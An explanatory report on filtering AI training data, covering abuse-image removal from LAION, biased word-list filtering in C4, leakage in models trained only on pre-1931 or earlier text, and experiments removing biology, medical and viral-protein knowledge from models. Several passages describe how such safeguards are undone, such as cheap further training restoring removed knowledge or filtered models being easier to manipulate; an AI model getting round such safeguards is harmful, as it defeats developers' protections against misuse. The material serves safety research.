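LAION withdrew the dataset at once and prepared a cleaned version over the following eight months (LAION, 2024). It compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and with a further list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, many of which probably no longer worked. LAION calls this an upper bound on the number of links to known abuse images. It isn't an upper bound for all abuse images, because the comparison could only find those already on a list. The two organisations'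 lists produced no more than 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came from Thiel's list alone.

As a further precaution, LAION removed every image-text pair whose image a classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and whose caption contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million pairs, roughly 29,000 for every link that had matched a list. Many of those pairs may have been unwanted for other reasons, but a cautious developer may still have to discard a lot of data to remove something very rare.

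Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. LAION could only urge people with old copies to delete or update them, and removing links does not change a model already trained on the images.

### Why it is hard to judge a document

Nearly everyone agrees that abuse images should be removed, but most filtering decisions are less clear. C4 was filtered using a list of "bad" words from a project to stop a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages that contained the word "gay", 36 per cent were not offensive or sexual,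 and some discussed topics such as same-sex marriage.

The list also removed some groups' writing much more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in what the software classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. These estimates are rough because the software had learned the differences from tweets. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to work less well for the people whose writing is missing. This is plausible, but they did not train models to test it.

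Classifiers avoid some of the crudest mistakes of a word list, but they flag different text as harmful, so a developer's choice of classifier determines what counts as harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people with Wikipedia pages. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, Profanity Check flagged 2,155, and Google's Perspective flagged 459. Profanity Check flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that FastText flagged.

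Quality filters were a poor substitute for filtering out harmful text directly. One that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of the sentences but kept more than 90 per cent of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that word lists tended to remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The list used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference came from sentences about pornographic actors. The list's makers presumably meant to remove these sentences, which may or may not be a fault depending on what the corpus is for.

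Better classifiers would reduce such errors, but some of the difficulty would remain, because the harm often depends on context. Hong and colleagues describe a news photograph whose caption named a school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had agreed to appear in the article, but probably not in a dataset for training AI. A phone number that serves as an advertisement on a shop's website may be a threat on a page that encourages harassment. An account of how a virus infects cells could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who reads it and what else they know.

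Harmful text can also be useful in training. GenLaw notes that a model trained without toxic text may be bad at summarising or explaining articles that contain it. Some researchers therefore prefer to leave such text in the data, so that the model can learn to recognise it, and to control the model's output instead. GenLaw also reports that Facebook's moderation system once flagged the text of the American Declaration of Independence as hate speech. A person would have seen the mistake immediately, but people can't check every decision across billions of documents.

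### Who can inspect a corpus

All these inspections were possible because anyone could download the data, but most leading developers do not publish their training data. Their models probably learn from much of the same web material, but outsiders can't tell whether it is filtered better or worse than in the public datasets. LAION argues that openness allowed others to find and fix the fault in its dataset. Because of that openness, the best-documented faults come from the most open projects, which is not evidence that closed datasets are cleaner.

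Developers often don't even describe their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no descriptions of it in the reports on GPT-4, Anthropic's first Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 or xAI's Grok-2. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google said only that it filtered out harmful content according to its own policies. These reports date from 2023 and 2024, but disclosure is still limited, as noted earlier. Exceptions include the Marin project and the Allen Institute for AI, which has released both its OLMo models and their corpus.

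Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do so for models released earlier. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets, the approximate amount of each type of data, and a general account of how the company removed illegal content. For scraped data, companies must list the top 10 per cent of website domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

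From such a summary, outsiders can learn roughly where a model's data came from, but they can't search the data. A summary of C4 would have named Google's patent site as a source, but it would not have revealed the machine translations there or whose writing the word list had removed. Hong and colleagues also worry that audits like theirs could lead developers to disclose even less, for fear of legal trouble.

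## Models trained only on text from before a given year

Nobody can check all of a web corpus, but researchers can choose a corpus with a much simpler boundary. Several teams have trained "vintage" or historical language models only on text written before a chosen year. This rule is easy to state, and every document has a true date, even if no catalogue records it correctly.

These models help to test both how data affects ability and how well people can control what the data contains. Their developers know that whole fields, such as computer programming, are missing from the data, and can see how a model performs in those fields without it. They can also detect when later text has got into the data. A model trained on text up to 1930 might predict another world war, but it could not predict the names of the laws that an American president would sign in 1933, so if it outputs those names,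 its data must include later text.

### What talkie learned from text before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web text.

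On average, the twin did better than talkie on standard tests. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie was clearly behind on knowledge. Some questions were unfair to talkie because they concerned things that did not exist in 1930, and dropping them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes partly from the subjects the old texts cover and partly from scanning errors.

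Scanning errors matter a lot because software had to transcribe every text from paper. In a controlled experiment using the same texts and the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70 per cent.

The style of a test can also make a historical model look less able than it is. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In one of their tests, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and guessing would score 25 per cent. They selected scenes that needed no modern knowledge and had a modern model rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies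 might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of the largest GPT-2 fell from 48 to 41.

Talkie beat its twin on questions about its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 866 questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930 to test whether each model gave the real historical answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie did so on 44 per cent of knowledge and reasoning questions, and its twin on 34 per cent. On questions that required filling a gap in a text, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent. Part of talkie's advantage comes from style, because a model trained on the web can give a higher probability to a wrong answer that sounds modern.

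When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's assistant version got 23 per cent of the knowledge questions right, against 96 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also better at matching the style of a requested year. The two models differ in much more than their training data, but the result shows that a model trained on later text can still imitate an earlier period.

Programming was the clearest test of an ability missing from the corpus. Levine and colleagues gave short Python problems to pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web text. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse, and all their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message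 by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily as they got larger. Data therefore limits what a model can do but doesn't completely determine it, since a model can combine a few examples in the prompt with something it learned from text about other subjects. Levine and colleagues think the cipher solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts per problem, some successes may have been luck.

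Later training can supply part of what a corpus lacked. A developer known as ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software and released the result as *talkie-1930-coder* in May 2026. It solved about 20 of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bugs in software projects and much harder than writing one-line programs. The date limit applies only to what talkie learned in pretraining, and anyone with the model's parameters can train it further.

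A date limit also reduces how much text is available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, while many recent open models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion. Comparisons between talkie and today's best models therefore can't separate the effect of missing subjects from the effect of having less data.

### How later text got in

The developers of talkie filtered its corpus for anachronisms with a tool that classified each document by its n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or characters. A phrase such as "Second World War" is an obvious warning sign, but a tool that classifies whole documents may miss one modern paragraph in a long old book.

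The filter let some later text through. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, gave answers that clearly drew on information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, his programme of economic reforms in the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when asked whether a second world war was coming, it answered that the madness of 1914 to 1918 had passed, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A single answer that shows no knowledge of an event is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned about it.

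Text from after the cutoff year can enter the training data through wrong catalogue dates, or through introductions and footnotes that editors add to old works. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in a 1960 edition. Modern AI models transcribe damaged pages more accurately than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

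Post-training can also introduce modern material, because ordinary instruction data consists of modern questions and answers. Levine and colleagues instead made their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that the modern judge inevitably influenced talkie's behaviour. After this training, the smaller version of talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

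Other teams use modern models to screen modern instruction data. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built models for financial research with a cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. They kept an instruction example only if GPT-4.1 rated it, with maximum confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. In tests on lists of American presidents, the models gave the correct name in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none from after. This is reassuring, but presidents are a small sample of the later knowledge that could leak.

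Asking a model to remove examples containing facts that could become outdated can leave in facts from after the cutoff, because some of them will stay true. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes giving a small OpenAI model this instruction. The prompt lists a statement about React 18 as acceptable, on the grounds that it is a historical fact about technology. But React 18 is a programming tool released in 2022, so a model trained with an earlier cutoff should not know about it.

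Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. They drew every answer in the instruction data from a passage in an old document, and software rejected any answer with a word or number that was not in the passage. An answer based on a passage about railways could not mention television unless the passage did. The only exceptions were common function words, such as "the" and "this", and limited corrections for word endings and scanning errors. A modern model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. The team then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for another 287,860 answers.

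The rule can't protect against a source with the wrong date, because it allows the words in that source. It may also have made the assistant less capable. In automated comparisons, TypewriterLM's two assistant versions beat GPT-1900 only 47 and 42 per cent of the time, although GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters. GPT-1900's developer used answers that modern models had written freely, but the two projects also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the strict rule affected capability.

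### Surprise and recall as tests of leakage

A language model's surprise at a text offers a way to test for leakage without asking the model any questions:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(text) / number of bytes

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and one byte is about one letter in English. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a description of 100 letters about 1,000 times less probable. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

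Luo and colleagues built a larger test of this kind from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, and talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern text, showed no such rise across the same centuries, but its surprise rose from 0.86 to 1.21 on the 38 events after its own cutoff in 2023.

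These averages show that the cutoffs had an effect, but they can hide small leaks. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model to explain events and give their years. They used 1,744 questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer, and Gemini also graded the models' answers. To pass the strict test, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed test did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of questions each model passed.

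| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, assistant version | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, smaller instruction set | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
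| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The low figures for later events are only partial evidence that the training data was clean. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leakage, but it also recalls almost nothing about events before its cutoff, so it would probably fail to recall a leaked event too. Under the relaxed test, talkie passed on about nine later events and TypewriterLM on about seven. Relative to what each model recalled from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM's rate was higher (3 per cent against 1.7), but there were too few events to show which corpus was cleaner.

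Post-training also changes how much a test can reveal. Before post-training, talkie passed the strict test on only 2.9 per cent of events before its cutoff and the relaxed test on 0.3 per cent of events after it. Some of the improvement after post-training may have come from the modern judge, but much of it probably came from knowledge the model already had and could not express as an answer. So a leak may go unnoticed until someone trains the model to answer questions or builds a larger model from the same corpus.

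TypewriterLM's leaks were informative because the researchers could look for their sources. Nearly 98 per cent of its corpus comes from books scanned at Harvard's library. The team had removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses, and lines with publishers' details. This cleaning dealt with modern traces in old books, but not with whole modern volumes listed under old dates. The catalogue can date a journal or other series by the year it began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

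One version of the model stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. A likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently drawing on the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The team has not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

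### Corpora with unreliable dates

For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918 and trained three small models on them. Catalogue dates were not enough to screen the texts. A check of 3,978 documents from outside Poland's digital libraries found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions still in copyright, and the date field had flagged none of them.

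Kocur searched the texts for signs of later writing, but many words and dates that seemed too recent appeared in texts that really were old. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for "tank" and "airfield" were already in use by 1918. An encyclopedia seemed to mention the year 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a document from 1908 mentioned 1968 as the year a loan would be paid off. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates. After the removal, the word "Hitler" appeared in no documents, down from 331.

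Searching the filtered data again for the same words only confirms that the filter ran. Kocur therefore tested the largest model on 14 later words that the filter had not targeted, including those for penicillin, radar and helicopter. The model's surprisal, which measures how improbable it rated the words, was 4.0 bits per byte. This was about the same as for the words the filter had targeted, compared with 0.9 for words from the period. When Kocur prompted the model about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

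Some later text remained because one library classified translations, even much newer ones, by the period of the original work. After training, Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too late, including Polish translations of Proust from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus, or 0.38 per cent if every doubtful case from that library is counted. As with the American series, the catalogue's information was correct but didn't describe the actual text in the corpus.

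Old Chinese books are harder to date because the main open collections give no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus had almost no text from the two centuries before the 1840 cutoff, but it contained twentieth-century material. When given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the model trained on this corpus correctly began to write the next name, which came into use in 1851.

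For a second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters, then applied further rules to books and paragraphs. The new corpus has 12,262 books. Nine of the eleven late names and phrases in the original audit disappeared or nearly disappeared, and the other two are also ordinary phrases in older Chinese. But the cleaning rules had targeted these same strings. A search for other signs of late text found at least four books that were probably too late, 14 dates from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests of the finished model revealed none of this material.

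Liu also trained two smaller models on the same corpus, but deliberately gave one of them 2.7 per cent more text, made up of court records and other books from after the cutoff. Liu then measured each model's surprise, or how poorly it predicts text, on histories compiled later and compared it with a modern model's. For the model without the extra text, this relative surprise was 33 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. The extra text cut the difference to 16 per cent, and the two models' results diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. A surprise test can evidently detect a few per cent of later text, but it can miss the much smaller amounts that a careful filter leaves behind.

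The experiment also showed that the effective cutoff was nearer 1820 than 1840. Liu defined the cutoff by when a text was written, and the court did not compile its records of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856, which put them past the cutoff. Even when every text in a corpus meets the date rule, the corpus can contain little about the last years before the cutoff.

### Boundaries vaguer than a date

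A date is nearly the easiest boundary to enforce on a general corpus, because libraries have already recorded the dates of most books, and experts who disagree about whether a text is from before 1913 can in principle settle the question. Removing pages that would help someone make a virus more dangerous is harder, because no catalogue marks them and experts may disagree about a page even after reading it. Of these examples, Liu's corpus comes closest to that harder case, because deciding what to include required judging the texts themselves.

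Leakage is also easier to recognise when text is filtered by date than by topic. Nobody could work out from text written before 1913 that the United States would pass a Civil Rights Act in 1964, so a model that knows this must have seen later text. If a filter removes text about viruses, however, a model might still work out a fact about them from permitted text on chemistry and general biology, much as talkie produced a decoding function without having learned to program. A correct answer would therefore not prove that the filter had missed anything, and a wrong answer could mean only that the model is weak, since weak models fail at many things that are in their data.

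Removing a subject may be easier in other ways than removing everything after a given year. A cutoff of 1930 excludes almost everything on the web, while a developer who removes part of biology can keep most of a modern corpus. The filter may also not need to be as strict. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. One modern physics textbook left in the training data could spoil that experiment. A developer who only wants a model to be bad at a subject can accept some missed documents, provided they don't contain the few details that matter most.

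## Experiments that remove a subject from the training data

Researchers can find out whether a model needs certain text to learn a subject by training two models with the same design and the same number of tokens, one on a full corpus and one on a copy without that text. They then test both on the forget domain (the removed subject) and the retain domain (everything else). Little differs between the two models except their data, so if the second does much worse on the forget domain, the missing text is probably the cause.

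Much of this research concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen users' requests and the model's answers. Once the parameters are public, the company can't screen how people use downloaded copies, and other people can cheaply train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A model that never learned a dangerous subject might be safer to release.

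### Biology linked to weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and questions and answers.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged the roughly 8 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The list was drawn from technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents could select which of the flagged documents to remove. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

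The researchers compared two main versions. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96 per cent. The team replaced those documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science in the training data about the same.

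Most of the removed documents were probably harmless. In a test set where about a third of the documents were relevant, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so an even larger share of the documents flagged there must have been irrelevant. Another version of the filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely relevant than not. That version removed just 0.94 per cent of the main corpus.

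O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so they are a stand-in for dangerous ability and don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a general test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25 per cent on each test.

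| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, without easily guessed questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

The first row is the least informative, because the options for many of the questions contain clues to the answer. Always choosing the longest option would score 46 per cent, which is better than either filtered model. For the second row, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. For the third, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on this third test.

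The filtered models might have scored badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 such questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two percentage points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

A crude word list was therefore enough to remove most of the knowledge these tests could detect, even though the 410 million documents were too many for anyone to read. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that general datasets are impossible to vet. But there wasn't much knowledge to remove, because the team stopped training its unfiltered model when it reached about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A much stronger model might learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

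O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the papers on the unwanted subject to contain false information, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. They expected this to make the models even worse at the subject, but it often raised their scores on WMDP-Bio. The researchers suspect that the models picked up enough of the field's vocabulary and style to guess better.

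### Putting the knowledge back

A safeguard on an open-weight model is useful only if other people can't easily remove it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering meets this standard by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

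One of the safeguards used for comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when the unwanted subject comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid this safeguard but did not make the filtered models any better at the subject. This fits the view that methods like circuit breaking mostly hide knowledge that is still in the parameters, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

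Filtering did not stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did, because they could find the answer in the text without having learned the facts beforehand. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the two methods protected against different things. No combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

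The result matters because many AI agents can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit from the result by giving everyone the filtered model and giving only trusted scientists a database of sensitive papers for it to read.

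Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour, even after safety training. Their hypothesis is that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas it needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. This leaves open what happens when developers filter out text about AI itself.

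### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document about gardening may contain one sentence about treating an infected cut. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or remove the gardening advice with it, so Rathi and Radford built a filter that works on individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities, and used biology as the closest subject to keep.

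Billions of tokens were too many to label by hand, so the researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often describe in words, such as "references to health and medical information". They used the medical features to label the tokens in a sample of documents, including ordinary words within medical phrases, such as "the" in "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of these tokens and used it to label the whole corpus. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11 per cent of tokens.

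Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In the first, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the second, which they call removal, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model could not read them. They compared filters of different strictness on models with 521 million parameters and found that token filtering could make a model as bad at medical text as document filtering did, with less damage to its performance on biology.

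They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the amount of computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If a filtered model takes 7,000 hours to train on a set of chips, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text after one hour on the same chips, the slowdown is 7,000. If the unfiltered model would need 233 hours, the slowdown is about 30.

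For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. As models got bigger, the unfiltered ones kept getting better at medicine, while the filtered ones improved much more slowly.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the researchers had to extend the trend line below the smallest model they trained to estimate C₀ for the largest. The figure is also based on loss on medical text, and a model can be much worse at predicting a text without being 7,000 times worse at anything a patient or doctor would notice.

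Other tests showed smaller effects in the same direction. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about as well on other subjects. When writing their own answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

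When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely medical. This strict filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything, though larger models were less affected.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

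Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs some knowledge of medicine to recognise a medical question and refuse it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asked new questions of both kinds. Models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and were not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

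Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the models trained with tokens removed, because they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why the filtered models could separate medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse a whole subject, but would find it harder to train it to refuse only some medical questions.

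### Viral proteins, and what "tamper-resistant" means

Filtering is already common in biological models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain, much as other language models predict words. These models can help researchers design medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models' parameters. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

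Larger models lost more from filtering, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. One task was to predict how mutations change a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when the models were trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, filtering barely changed the gain from scale, which was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

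The losses were uneven, however. Among the families with enough data to compare, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss of skill at filling in viral proteins. They were also the family that the unfiltered models handled best. For the family that includes influenza, predictions of the effects of mutations hardly changed. Filtering apparently made little difference for some viruses because even the unfiltered models had learned little about them.

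The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. This cost more for larger models, but even the largest took at most 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. At 4 dollars an hour, that is between 47 and 79 dollars.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text could also undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars, since one of its long training runs took about 10 hours on a single chip, compared with more than 15,000 chip-hours to train the original model. The two studies agree on the facts, though these results seem to contradict the claim that filtering resists tampering. "Tamper-resistant" only compares filtering with other safeguards, which cost even less to remove. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that 300 million tokens of further training is not very much in absolute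 terms.

They argue that the main obstacle may be finding the right text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they used a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which could be harder to collect. This obstacle is much smaller for viral proteins, because public databases contain huge numbers of sequences. So filtering might seriously hinder an amateur who wants a language model to explain an obscure laboratory technique, but do little to stop a biologist with a protein model and a small budget.

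### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

A developer who has removed documents from a corpus can also use them as examples of what a model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on a corpus without its most medical documents, which had made up 20 per cent of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text:

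θ(new) = θ(old) + η∇L

The formula differs from ordinary gradient descent only in its plus sign, which makes the loss on the medical text go up instead of down. Glarou and Jaggi then trained each model further on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" here means an attempt to suppress medical knowledge after pretraining on the filtered corpus.

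| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much text as with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. The side effects were small. The model's loss on general web text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with document filtering alone.

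All the amounts in the table are tiny. Two million tokens are about 1.5 million words, or perhaps 15 to 20 books. *Deep Ignorance* seemed to show much greater resistance, but O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well it predicted medical papers. A model may quickly get better at predicting papers by picking up their style before it has learned much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models did worse than the document-filtered models throughout the experiment, but by the end they no longer did worse than the token-filtered ones.

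The table also shows why a compute slowdown is a poor guide to how hard a filter is to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal caused a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, token removal only about doubled the amount of text needed to restore the loss.

### Confining a subject to part of the model

Another approach is to let a model learn the subject but control where it stores what it learns. Pruning a finished model is difficult because different skills share parameters, as the parity experiments showed. Developers can instead set aside some parameters before training, arrange for text on the unwanted subject to change mainly those parameters, and delete them later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method of this kind, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes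 modules of specialised knowledge that a developer can switch on or off.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that this could give a developer two models for little more than the cost of training one: a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. It might also work better with imperfect labels because, as Rathi and Radford note, a model could in principle learn to send unlabelled text on the subject to the same parameters. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to delete the module, because anyone with the parameters could switch it back on.

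### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

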